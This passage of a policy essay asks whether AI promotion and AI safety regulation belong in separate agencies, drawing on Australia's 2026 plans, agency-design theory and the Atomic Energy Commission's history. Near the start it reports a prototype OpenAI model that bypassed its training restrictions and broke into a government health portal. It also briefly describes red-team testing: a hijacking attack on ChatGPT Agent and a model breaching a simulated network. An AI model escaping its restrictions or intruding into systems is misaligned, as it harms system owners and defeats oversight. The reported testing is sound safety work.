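# Separating the promotion of AI from its safety regulation

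## What it means to promote AI and to regulate its safety

Governments help new industries grow and also limit the harm they can do. Separating promotion from safety regulation means giving these jobs to different organisations, so that the officials who regulate an industry are not also responsible for its growth. The best-known example is American nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed and regulated it until 1974, when Congress split the commission into a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and a development agency. AI raises the same issue because several of the government bodies that test AI models are part of departments whose job is to build up the industry. The American one belongs to the Department of Commerce, the British one to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Australian one to the Department of Industry, Science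 and Resources.

In Australia, promoting AI and regulating its safety came close to conflicting in 2026. In June, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a government health-statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a general inbox that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the model had not reached sensitive personal data. On 10 November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties. The country's AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute is part of the industry department.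 When the industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced it in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, he promised to keep Australians safe and, in the next paragraph, spoke of attracting investment. OpenAI, meanwhile, is helping to build a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney.

Suppose the institute's testers find that OpenAI's next model is unsafe. The finding goes to a department whose minister presumably wants the data centre finished. That interest could affect the department's response even if nobody there is corrupt or careless. Officials might ask for another round of tests or accept a promise from the company. They might also act at once, because a second breach would scare voters and investors. People outside the department, including OpenAI, may not be able to tell in advance how officials will respond.

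### Promotion, safety regulation and the dual mandate

Promotion is government work meant to make an industry grow, such as funding, export support, faster approvals and advocacy. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was promoting AI when he said in July 2026 that his government was "serious about attracting frontier AI investment" (quoted in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*). The officials now designing quicker approvals for data centres are also promoting AI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that the US administration's stated aim is global technological dominance.

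Safety regulation means setting, checking and enforcing limits on what an industry may do, to prevent harm. Australia's proposals would do all three. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists duties to maintain security controls, let outsiders evaluate models and report incidents rapidly, with penalties for companies that fail. The definitions and thresholds are not yet settled. The bodies that already exist in the US and UK do much less. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, only check models, under voluntary agreements with the developers.

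A dual mandate makes one body responsible for both promoting an industry and regulating its safety. It can come from a statute or from a minister's list of responsibilities. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, openly holds both aims. In The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, she calls for a safety regime like that of civil aviation and describes trust as core to a vibrant AI hub. She argues that without assurances of safety, neither passengers nor crew would board a plane, and civil aviation would never have grown. This is about as good a case for the dual mandate as there is, and over decades it is probably right. It helps less with a single decision, because investment lost by delaying a model appears in this year's figures, while nobody sees an accident that the delay prevented.

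Whether a body has a dual mandate also depends on how far up the hierarchy one looks. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise their regulators, observes that the number of missions falls as one moves down from ministry to agency to division. At the level of the cabinet, every government both promotes and regulates. Separation therefore changes who has to settle the conflict between the two missions, and how visibly, but never removes it.

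### From one agency to two

Structural separation places promotion and safety regulation in different organisations with different heads. Internal separation keeps both in one organisation but in different units with separate reporting lines. Governments have used several versions of each. The first four examples below draw on Carrigan and Poole. The fifth is from *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The study examines what AI regulators could learn from the regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions.

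| Arrangement | Who settles a conflict between the tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One agency with both tasks | The agency's own staff, case by case | The US Bureau of Land Management leases public land to oil and gas firms and regulates their production on it |
| Separate units under one head | The head of the agency | The former US Minerals Management Service kept revenue collection and offshore operations under different associate directors |
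| Two agencies under one minister | The minister | Before that service existed, the US Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management, both in the Department of the Interior, divided offshore development, its regulation and revenue collection between them |
| A separate agency outside the ministry | The head of government or the legislature | The NRC regulates nuclear power and has no task of developing it |
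| A safety regulator that also has a growth duty | The regulator's own staff | British medicines regulators check safety and effectiveness first and, as a secondary aim, support an "enabling environment" for the industry |

Collecting oil revenue is not promotion, so that example fits less well, although an office that collects more when more oil flows has a similar interest. The growth duty in the bottom row is also less separate than its place suggests. It is a legal duty on a regulator to have regard to economic growth while it carries out its main task, and Britain imposes one on many regulators by statute. A regulator with this duty is separate from the promoting ministry but takes on a weaker form of the ministry's promoting task.

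Australia's institute is a unit of the industry department, so it belongs in the second row for now. The planned regulator could fall in any of the lower rows, depending on which minister it answers to and what else Parliament tells it to consider. But according to Piper Alderman, the institute would supply the regulator's technical expertise, so even a regulator wholly outside the industry department would rely on testers inside it.

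### Separation is not political independence

People who want an "independent" AI regulator often mean both that it should be separate from the promotion of AI and that it should be politically independent, or protected from direction or dismissal by elected leaders. Carrigan and Poole distinguish the two, calling the range of an agency's tasks its horizontal structure and its relation to politicians its vertical structure. Legislatures create political independence by letting a president remove the agency's head only for good cause, by putting a board with fixed terms and a partisan balance in charge, or by letting the agency fund itself through fees instead of yearly appropriations. Political independence comes in degrees, and the legal text can be misleading. In developing countries, according to research that Carrigan and Poole review, how often central bank governors lose their jobs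 is a better guide to a bank's independence than its statute.

An agency can be separate from the promotion of industry and still lack political independence. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against discrimination at work and promotes no industry. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed a general counsel with pro-industry views, and the number of lawsuits the commission filed fell almost immediately. It rose as abruptly when the counsel left. The Federal Reserve is closer to the opposite case. It funds itself, mainly from interest on government securities, and the law protects its governors from dismissal over policy, but it runs monetary policy as well as supervising banks. Monetary policy is not the promotion of banking, so the parallel is loose. Still, critics complained after the financial crisis that monetary policy, the bigger task, had crowded out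 supervision, which is the same complaint that people make about dual mandates.

The same distinction applies to international bodies. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask whether the United Nations' new panel of AI scientists is independent of industry and, separately, whether it is independent of states. They compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose most serious problem, they think, is that governments approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line, not how it is funded. A regulator with no promotional task and no political pressure on it may still come to serve the firms it oversees, which political scientists call capture. Carrigan and Poole note that political independence can make capture more likely, by weakening public accountability, or less likely, when the industry has captured the politicians.

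The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Moving AI testing out of a commerce department frees it from that department's interest in growth, but a president or prime minister who wants growth can still dismiss the new agency's head. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues against a regulator under White House control and for independent standard-setting and auditing. That objection is to political control, so it would apply just as much to an agency whose only task is safety.

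### What credible enforcement consists of

Enforcement is credible when a body has the power, the capacity and the will to act against a firm, and when others believe it has them. Any one of these conditions can be missing while the others are met, and the evidence of a gap differs depending on which one is missing.

Testers without legal power can only report the problems they find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a skilled example of such testing. CAISI's staff found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI presents the episode as a success for voluntary collaboration, and it may well have been one. But an agency that works by agreement cannot insist on access if a company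 declines, or hold back a product if the company disagrees about the risk. Signs that an agency lacks legal power are that companies refuse its requests without consequences and that it never issues orders or fines. Hatheway makes the same objection to a plan the White House was weighing in May 2026, under which officials would review new models before release but would not necessarily be able to block one.

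A regulator that lacks capacity depends on the firm's own tests, acts after long delays, and first hears of violations from the company or the press. Funding is a rough measure of capacity. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American equivalent at $10 million, and counts more than 100 technical staff at AISI. Even with those resources, AISI can keep its tests ahead of new models only briefly. It spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In Australia, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the November plan by asking where the qualified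 people would come from.

A dual mandate most directly threatens a regulator's will to enforce, which is also the hardest part to observe. A low number of penalties is poor evidence that will is lacking, because a regulator that firms fear may seldom need to fine anyone. Better evidence is a gap between what the staff know and what the agency does, such as documented violations with no case opened or senior officials repeatedly overruling inspectors. A sudden change in enforcement after a change of leadership is also evidence. The drop in lawsuits at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was so fast that a fall in discrimination is unlikely to explain it.

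A regulator's effectiveness also depends on what firms and the public believe about it. If firms do not expect enforcement, they postpone repairs and report late. If the public does not trust the agency, a clean test result will not reassure people, even when it is correct. Carrigan and Poole argue that a visible conflict of goals can damage an agency's credibility whether or not it has affected any decision. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the public partly blamed the Minerals Management Service's double role as revenue collector and regulator. Later research cast doubt on this explanation because the revenue and regulatory groups had worked in relative isolation, but by then the government had already broken up the agency. Credibility is therefore a reason to separate the tasks even if doing so does not improve decisions. It is a weaker reason, though, and public distrust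 does not prove that enforcement is lax.

### Four questions for the evidence

The case for separation, and the case against it, come down to these questions.

1. Does combining the tasks weaken enforcement? Smakman and Davies conclude from medicines and finance that secondary objectives on innovation and competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit. Cause is hard to isolate here. Calls to split an agency usually follow a disaster, when its budget, leaders and legal powers may be changing too, so a simple comparison of before and after can credit separation with improvements that came from something else.

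2. Does separating them cause over-caution, meaning the refusal or delay of activities whose benefits exceed their expected harm? Patients who wait for a good medicine bear a real cost. Lost investment, on the other hand, is not enough to show over-caution. Albanese warned, in a speech that International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) quotes, that legislating for every risk could mean "missing out on investment altogether". Some of the investment that a strict regulator drives away may be investment that a country is better off without. The evidence has to weigh the benefits lost against the harm avoided.

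3. Does separation cost the regulator information? Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 2010 that running monetary policy and supervising banks each made the Fed better at the other. The offshore oil agencies in the table's third row coordinated so badly that observers blamed them for the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in government revenue, and the Minerals Management Service came into being partly to fix that. In AI the loss might be smaller. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, by Hatheway's figures, and it is not obvious that a trade ministry knows much about frontier models that a separate regulator could not learn from the companies.

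4. Does it last? Australia's industry ministry consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, as a release from the Australian Government (2024) records. The same Labor government shelved them in December 2025, to the satisfaction of business, according to Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. Eleven months later it announced binding rules again. Those were reversals about rules, which are easier to drop than an agency is to abolish. But a government can also wear down a separate regulator without abolishing it, by adding a growth duty, replacing its head or cutting its budget.

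## What theory predicts when one agency has both tasks

An agency that both promotes an industry and regulates its safety has to divide its staff's time between the two jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how people divide their time when an employer can measure only some of their work. Its opening example is a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores. This probably makes her work harder on the basic skills that the tests cover. But her time is limited, so she spends less of it encouraging curiosity or teaching children to write well, which the tests don't measure. The model shows that critics who would rather pay teachers a flat salary can be right even when the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

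If we ignore the cost of making a worker's income uncertain, the best bonus for a measured task is B₁ − dB₂. Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of the same amount of effort on the unmeasured one, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If d is 1 and extra effort is worth more on the unmeasured task, the bonus should be negative.

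When one agency has both tasks, its promotion work is usually easier to measure than its safety work. Officials can count the data centres under construction, the money companies have pledged and the days it took to approve an application. A year without an accident is harder to interpret, because the inspectors may have done well or the country may have been lucky.

The multitask argument is harder to apply to government because most civil servants earn a fixed salary. In the model, people are willing to work up to some limit without a bonus, and on flat pay they will divide that time however the employer asks. An agency of such people would have no bias towards promoting AI. The argument therefore applies only if promoting AI brings some reward that safety work does not, such as a bigger budget, a minister's gratitude or a better next job.

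Holmstrom and Milgrom also give two answers for an employer whose workers put too much attention into some tasks. One is to forbid those tasks, which can be worth doing even when the tasks are valuable. They had in mind things like personal phone calls at work, so the parallel with promotion is loose, but it explains how a government could want AI promoted and still be right to keep its regulator from promoting it. The other answer is to give the tasks to different people. With two workers and many small tasks, the best arrangement gives one worker all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure.

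This supports structural separation, as is usually said, but the separation it supports is between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure. Regulation includes both. Licences issued per month are as easy to count as investment, so a regulator with no promotional task might still hurry its reviews to raise that number. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some tasks cannot be separated, because a worker can always work faster by taking less care.

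### Careers and missions

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, study officials who work hard because outsiders will judge their ability by the results, which affects their later careers. Having several missions weakens this incentive because the results then reveal less about an official's ability. The incentive is weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders do not know which ones the agency is really pursuing. Officials may then put in less effort overall, rather than shift it from one task to another as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher model.

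Another result is that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy, so a dual mandate may also reduce a regulator's political independence. Dewatripont and colleagues find that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives. Because this result is about individual officials rather than whole agencies, it suggests that internal separation could recover some of what is lost by combining the tasks, if inspectors spent their careers inspecting.

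Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, draws on this literature to predict that an agency will neglect a goal that outsiders cannot easily measure and that interferes with what the agency sees as its main job. Agencies could try to measure such goals better, but Biber doubts that many will, partly because of inertia and partly because an agency needs staff who are committed to its mission. Some observers complain, for example, that the US Forest Service puts timber ahead of recreation and wildlife, although it manages the same land for all three.

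On this account, a dual mandate does not necessarily damage safety. An agency whose staff see themselves as safety inspectors, and do only a little promotion, might still protect safety quite well. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, points out that rational officials can settle on any of several possible missions. Two agencies with the same statute could therefore end up with different priorities, perhaps because of who ran them first.

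### A worked example

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the effect on a single decision. A company asks permission for a project that brings a benefit B of 10 but has a probability p of an accident that causes a loss L of 1,000. The project is worth approving if the benefit exceeds the expected loss, pL, which means p must be below B/L, or 1%.

Officials do not feel all of the benefit or all of the loss themselves. Say that they feel a share g of the benefit and a share b of the loss. They then approve whenever

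p < gB / (bL)

A dual agency might feel the whole benefit (g = 1), because investment is part of its job, but only 30% of the loss (b = 0.3), because accidents are rare and the company will take much of the blame. It would then approve anything with a risk below 3.3%. A safety-only agency might feel the whole loss (b = 1) but only a tenth of the benefit (g = 0.1), so it would approve only what has a risk below 0.1%.

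| Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Right decision | Dual agency | Safety-only agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | Approve | Approves | Refuses, and the country forgoes a net gain of 5 |
| 2% | 20 | Refuse | Approves, at a net cost of 10 | Refuses |

Which mistake matters more depends on the projects companies propose. If their risks are spread evenly between zero and 5%, the average loss per application from mistakes is 5.4 for the dual agency and 0.8 for the safety-only agency. If every project has a risk below 1%, the dual agency makes no mistakes, and the safety-only agency forgoes about four-fifths of the available gain. People who disagree about separation may be disagreeing about p, which is largely guesswork for new AI models.

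The over-caution comes from the same measurement problem as the laxity. A regulator's mistaken approvals are easier to see than its mistaken refusals, because an accident has identifiable victims and a date, while most of the people a refused product would have helped never find out.

The threshold equals 1% × g/b, so a growth duty raises it by raising g. If the duty lifts the safety-only agency's g from 0.1 to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.6%, and the agency now makes both decisions in the table correctly. But a regulator that feels 30% of both the loss and the benefit already has the correct threshold of 1%, because its g and b are equal. A growth duty that doubles its g raises the threshold to 2%, twice what it should be. Whether the duty helps therefore depends on whether the regulator was too cautious before. The duty might also lower b, if it takes up time that staff would have spent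 on safety.

### Carrigan's model of loyal agencies

The problems described so far arise because officials' interests differ from the public's. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, asks whether an agency's structure still matters when the agency wants exactly what the politician in charge wants but lacks information.

In the model, a politician has two goals. Carrigan uses the example of offshore oil, where the goals are to prevent a large spill and to collect a set amount of tax. Promotion could replace tax collection as the second goal. The politician gets a payoff of 1 + δ if both tasks succeed, α if only the spill is prevented, 1 − α if only the tax is collected, and nothing if both fail. Outside conditions make each task either possible or impossible, with even odds. If a task is possible, its chance of success equals the share of the budget spent on it.

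With two agencies, the politician sets each budget before anyone knows the conditions. The budgets reflect her priorities, but if one task turns out to be hopeless, its money is wasted. A single agency with both tasks can move money between them after it sees the conditions, but it does not know for certain which goal she puts first.

As long as the politician would fund both tasks, she does better with one agency when

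2δ(1 − k²) + (1 + k)²(4α − 2μ − 1)(2μ − 1) > 4(2α − 1)²

where k is the correlation between the conditions for the two tasks and μ is the agency's best estimate of α. The term with δ is the gain from moving money around. It grows with the extra value of achieving both goals, and it is largest when k is zero, because then the politician cannot guess how conditions for one task relate to conditions for the other. The term with μ contains the effect of clarity. To give a feel for the sizes, here are the politician's expected payoffs if she cares mostly about safety (α = 0.9) and δ is 2, again as an illustration.

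| Arrangement | Conditions unrelated (k = 0) | Conditions usually alike (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Two agencies | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One agency that knows safety comes first | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| One agency with no idea which comes first | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One agency convinced that tax comes first | 0.44 | 0.39 |

When conditions for the two tasks are unrelated, a single agency does better than two even if it has no idea what the politician wants, and does worse only if it is confidently wrong. When conditions are usually alike, it must be about two-thirds sure of her priorities to do better than two agencies. Clearing up its doubts also helps more in that case, because priorities matter only when both tasks are possible and compete for money. Carrigan highlights an odd result in the bottom two rows. If an agency is wrong about the politician's priorities, she is better off when it is unsure of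 itself, so she may sometimes prefer to stay vague.

For promotion and safety, though, k is most likely negative. In Carrigan's example, a rise in the oil price brings in more tax but also more drilling, and so more chances of a spill. Similarly, a jump in the abilities of AI models probably attracts investment while making the models harder to test. Carrigan writes that goals are typically best kept separate when outside changes affect them differently, but his payoffs do not obviously support this. If conditions always favour one task and rule out the other, a single agency puts its whole budget into whichever task is possible and gives the politician a payoff of 0.5, while two agencies with fixed budgets give her at most 0.45.

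In this model, the single agency does better because it can move all the money out of safety whenever conditions turn against safety work. That makes sense if spending on safety achieves nothing in bad conditions, as the model assumes. But inspections are presumably worth more than usual during an actual drilling boom, so the freedom to move inspectors to the tax office at that point, which is an advantage in the model, would be alarming in practice.

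Carrigan's result also depends heavily on the assumption that officials are loyal. He defends it with research showing that politicians have considerable control over agencies, and with evidence that many public servants believe in their agency's mission. He notes that models without this assumption give much less support for combining the tasks. Dewatripont and colleagues give little reason to combine them, and the political scientist Michael Ting found in 2002 that a politician would consider it only if she wanted more of both tasks done than the officials did. In the terms of the worked example, Carrigan's officials would never have b = 0.3, because they feel benefits and losses in full and are unsure only how to weigh them.

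### Settling the conflict inside one agency or between two

The best argument for combining the tasks is that somebody has to weigh the benefit against the risk, and only an agency with both tasks has that job. If its g and b are both close to 1, it gets every decision in the worked example right. A safety-only agency with b = 1 and g = 0.1 must get at least one of them wrong, even if it is competent and honest.

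Carrigan and Poole list better information sharing and less duplicated work among the benefits of combined missions. A combined agency may also have better access to companies. A company that wants help with permits or export rules has a reason to show officials what it is building, whereas it may send its lawyers to meet a regulator that can only punish it. But officials who depend on a company's goodwill for this access may hesitate to risk losing it.

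The weak point is the assumption that b stays close to 1. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) attributes the troubles of agencies with many programmes largely to their having to both support and restrain the same people or firms. Promoting and regulating frontier AI would be an extreme case, because so few companies develop the most advanced models. An agency that helped farmers and inspected chemical plants would also have two tasks, but it could be strict with the plants without upsetting the farmers.

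Separating the two tasks exposes disagreements that a single agency might settle in a meeting nobody outside knows about. In the worked example, the promotional agency and the safety-only agency agree on projects with a risk below 0.1% or above 3.3%. Between those levels, the promotional agency wants to approve and the safety-only agency wants to refuse. They therefore disagree about the project with a 2% risk, and the promoters have to say what the benefit is while the regulator has to explain how it arrived at the risk. A minister or a legislature can hear both and decide.

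Separation works only if whoever settles the dispute weighs both sides. If the regulator has a veto, the threshold falls to 0.1%, which reflects the regulator's over-caution. If a minister always sides with the promoters, the threshold stays at 3.3%, and separation changes very little beyond leaving a record of the warning.

The two bodies can also have more or less power over each other. *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), by J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, describes agencies that take part in one another's decisions so that certain goals are not ignored. In Biber's account of their model, the outside agency's comments have little or no legal force. They work by persuading the deciding agency, putting political pressure on it, and pushing it to measure what it has neglected. At the other end of Biber's scale is an agency that can block another's decision. The US Fish and Wildlife Service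 comes close to this under the Endangered Species Act, because citizens can sue to enforce its findings. Blocking power protects the neglected goal better, but it brings litigation and delay. An AI testing body that can only advise is at the lobbying end of the scale, whichever department it belongs to.

Biber doubts that splitting an agency is often feasible, because its goals may be too entangled. In the worked example, approving a project is a single decision that carries both a benefit and a risk, and that would still be true if the agency were split.

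### What would refute each theory

One rival view is that structure matters less than all of this implies. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* (2024) uses the annual reports of three US bank regulators to trace how they organised consumer protection, and how often they examined banks for it, from the 1960s to 2006. The regulators first resisted the task and then accepted it. They dismantled part of their consumer protection work in the 1980s, rebuilt it, and let it decline again before the subprime crisis. The paper attributes these changes to the agencies' own history, the politics of the day and financial crises. If that is right, a safety regulator's priorities could swing just as widely after a split as before it.

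Under most of these theories, a dual mandate can weaken enforcement, so finding weak enforcement at an agency with both tasks does little to show which theory is right. Evidence about where the weakness appears and what corrects it is more useful for distinguishing between them.

| Theory | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort follows measurement (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Dual agencies check safety less thoroughly than single-task agencies with the same money and powers, and the gap narrows where safety is easy to measure | No gap, or one just as wide where safety is easy to measure |
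| Mixed missions weaken careers (Dewatripont and colleagues) | Officials with several or unclear missions put in less effort, and politicians allow them less autonomy | Agencies with several missions work as hard and have as much autonomy as focused ones |
| Secondary goals lose out (Biber) | The same goal suffers year after year: one that is hard to measure and conflicts with the main job | Neglect falls just as often on goals that are easy to measure |
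| Coordination against clarity (Carrigan) | Clear priorities improve a combined agency without a split, and splitting does most harm where staff and money need to move between tasks | Clearer priorities make no difference, or splits help even where the tasks need close coordination |
| Unequal shares of benefit and loss (the worked example) | Dual agencies approve projects whose expected harm exceeds their benefit, and safety-only agencies refuse projects that are worth having | Both kinds of agency stop at the same level of risk |
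| Swinging priorities (*Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior*) | Enforcement rises and falls with politics and crises while the structure stays the same | A split with no disaster behind it changes enforcement, and the change survives later governments |

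## The Atomic Energy Commission and its division in 1974

The AEC had its dual mandate over civilian nuclear power for twenty years, from 1954. Historians on the staff of its successor, the NRC, have written the fullest accounts of that period. They had access to the files and say they were free to write what they chose. Still, the NRC exists because Congress accepted the case against the AEC, so its historians may be slightly more inclined than others to believe that case.

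### Three tasks for five commissioners

Until 1954 the government had a monopoly on nuclear technology and used it mostly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) explains that the act also left the AEC with three tasks: to continue the weapons programme, to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Congress told the agency to "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Five commissioners, appointed by the president for five-year terms, were in charge of all three tasks.

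Few people in 1954 thought the country needed nuclear electricity soon. Officials wanted reactors because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, and because they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. The utilities were less keen, since nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants for years. A General Electric manager also told Congress that accidents were possible however careful the industry was. So in January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for companies that built reactors, and to lend them government fuel free of charge for seven years. The AEC would then have to regulate plants that it had persuaded companies to build.

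AEC officials cared about safety, partly because they thought one serious accident could finish the industry. But they also worried about strict rules. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". With so few reactors running, nobody could be very confident about which regulations were unnecessary. For instance, engineers did not yet know how long steel would last under stress inside a reactor.

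### The Fermi permit

The first big test came in January 1956, when a consortium under Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The consortium later named the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) follows the application almost day by day.

The reactor was a fast breeder, meaning it would turn ordinary uranium into plutonium at least as fast as it used its own fuel. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would carry off the heat. The AEC had one small breeder of its own, in Idaho, and part of that reactor's core had melted during an experiment in November 1955.

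To build a reactor, a company needed a construction permit from the AEC, for which it had to give only "reasonable assurance" that the finished plant would be safe. It needed a separate licence to operate the plant. The AEC took advice on both from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. In a letter of 6 June 1956, the panel concluded that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the Detroit group's reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. It wanted many more experiments. A larger government breeder might have answered some of the questions, but the AEC did not expect to have it running until 1959, about when the Detroit group hoped to start its reactor.

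The advisers agreed on the letter but disagreed about how worried to be. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the panel's work on breeders, was in the more optimistic minority. Some of the others wanted a full prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks thought that the panel should take the most cautious view, and that the commissioners should then decide how much risk to accept, given the national importance of the programme. An agency that both promotes and regulates a technology is supposed to be good at this kind of weighing.

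The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had by then partly committed himself to the project. At a House appropriations subcommittee hearing on 28 June, Clarence Cannon, a Democrat who wanted the government to build reactors itself, attacked him for making too little progress. Strauss replied that the Detroit group would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there. The group did not have a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee to argue for a bigger research budget, not to stop the reactor.

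Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson about the warning. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC, and later wrote that Murray expected the AEC to ignore it. When Anderson asked for the letter, the AEC's staff did not want to hand it over. Harold Price, the head of licensing, argued that such advice was an internal matter while a decision was pending.

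The commissioners granted the permit in early August. In their defence, they could still refuse an operating licence, and until then the company was risking its own money. But refusing a licence is much harder once the reactor has been built, and the group had already spent $8 million by June. The car workers' union fought the permit in court until 1961, when the Supreme Court upheld it.

In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and part of the core melted, though without a dangerous release of radiation. The accident had little to do with the questions the panel had stressed, so it does not settle who was right in 1956. It does fit Brooks's more general argument at the time for a prototype, which was that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them from "apparently trivial detail".

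Strauss's promise to attend the groundbreaking is better evidence of bias than the permit. A commission with no interest in promotion might have granted the same conditional permit, but its chairman would have had no reason to tell Congress the starting date before the commission voted.

### Separating the regulators inside the AEC

After the quarrel over the permit, the Joint Committee considered taking regulation away from the AEC. A 1957 study by the committee's staff found strong arguments against a separate agency at that stage. Congress instead made licensing more open through that year's Price-Anderson Act, which was mainly about insurance for nuclear accidents. The act made the advisory panel's reports public and required a public hearing before the AEC licensed any power reactor.

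The AEC was meanwhile reorganizing its own staff. Price and the agency's general counsel, William Mitchell, wanted the regulators to keep drawing on the experts who developed reactors while staying independent of them. They proposed that the head of regulation report either to the general manager, who ran the whole agency day to day, including reactor development, or directly to the commissioners. Staff objected to the second option because it would give the agency two chief administrators and duplicate much of the support work. In October 1957 the commissioners decided that the head of regulation would report to the general manager.

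In 1959 the AEC added an assistant general manager for regulation and safety, who was supposed to raise the standing of the work. Mazuzan and Walker describe how the change instead moved the regulators a step further down the hierarchy, because Price now had to get this official's agreement before he could take an issue to the general manager or the commissioners.

In 1961 the AEC adopted the design it had rejected four years earlier. Price became Director of Regulation and reported directly to the five commissioners, while the general manager kept the weapons programme, the laboratories and reactor development. This separated regulation fairly cleanly from the AEC's other work, since the two lines of command met only at the commissioners. The arrangement lasted until Congress abolished the AEC.

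The change did little for public trust. The commissioners who made the final decision on licences were still responsible for making nuclear power succeed. According to *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report of the Senate Committee on Government Operations, their development duties outweighed their regulatory ones "many times over", which was why they needed a director to handle regulation for them.

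The regulators had no safety research staff of their own, so they also depended on the developers for knowledge. Managers on the development side ran the safety research, and contractors carried it out, mostly in AEC-owned laboratories. In 1969, regulation received only $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors.

A 1957 reform limited the commissioners' access to their own safety experts. Once the AEC had announced a hearing on a reactor, the regulatory staff could discuss the merits of the case with the commissioners only on the public record. The rule was meant to make the hearings fair, but the commissioners still needed advice. They had to get it from lawyers who were not on the case and from the agency's other divisions, some of which promoted atomic energy.

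### Calvert Cliffs and a new chairman

Most Americans who thought about nuclear power in the early 1960s seem to have favoured it. By the end of the decade, utilities were ordering reactors in large numbers, the environmental movement had emerged, and public opinion was turning against nuclear power. Walker (1992) writes in *Containing the Atom* that both sides of the nuclear debate sharply criticised the AEC.

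The AEC's worst defeat in court was over the environment rather than accidents. A law that took effect in 1970 required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. Under the AEC's rules, its licensing boards did not have to consider effects other than radiation unless somebody at the hearing raised them, and they could accept another agency's certificate on water quality without doing their own assessment. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for them and told the AEC to weigh for itself the environmental costs and benefits of each plant, including those already under construction.

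The AEC read the law in the way that would have delayed the fewest licences. One would expect this of an agency that promotes an industry, but many agencies with no industry to promote also resisted the new paperwork.

James Schlesinger, an economist, became chairman a few weeks later and decided not to appeal the court order. In October 1971 he told nuclear executives not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles, and said its job was to act as a referee for the public. He hired more licensing staff, and in 1972 he merged seven regulatory divisions into three. The new chairman and the court order had changed how the agency behaved, although its mandate was still the same.

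This counts against the idea that a dual mandate determines what an agency does. But relying on the chairman is a less reassuring solution, because the policy may not outlast him. Schlesinger left in January 1973 to run the Central Intelligence Agency. His successor, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, happened to go further in the same direction. She moved safety research out of the division that developed reactors, though it stayed on the general manager's side of the agency.

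### The hearings on emergency core cooling

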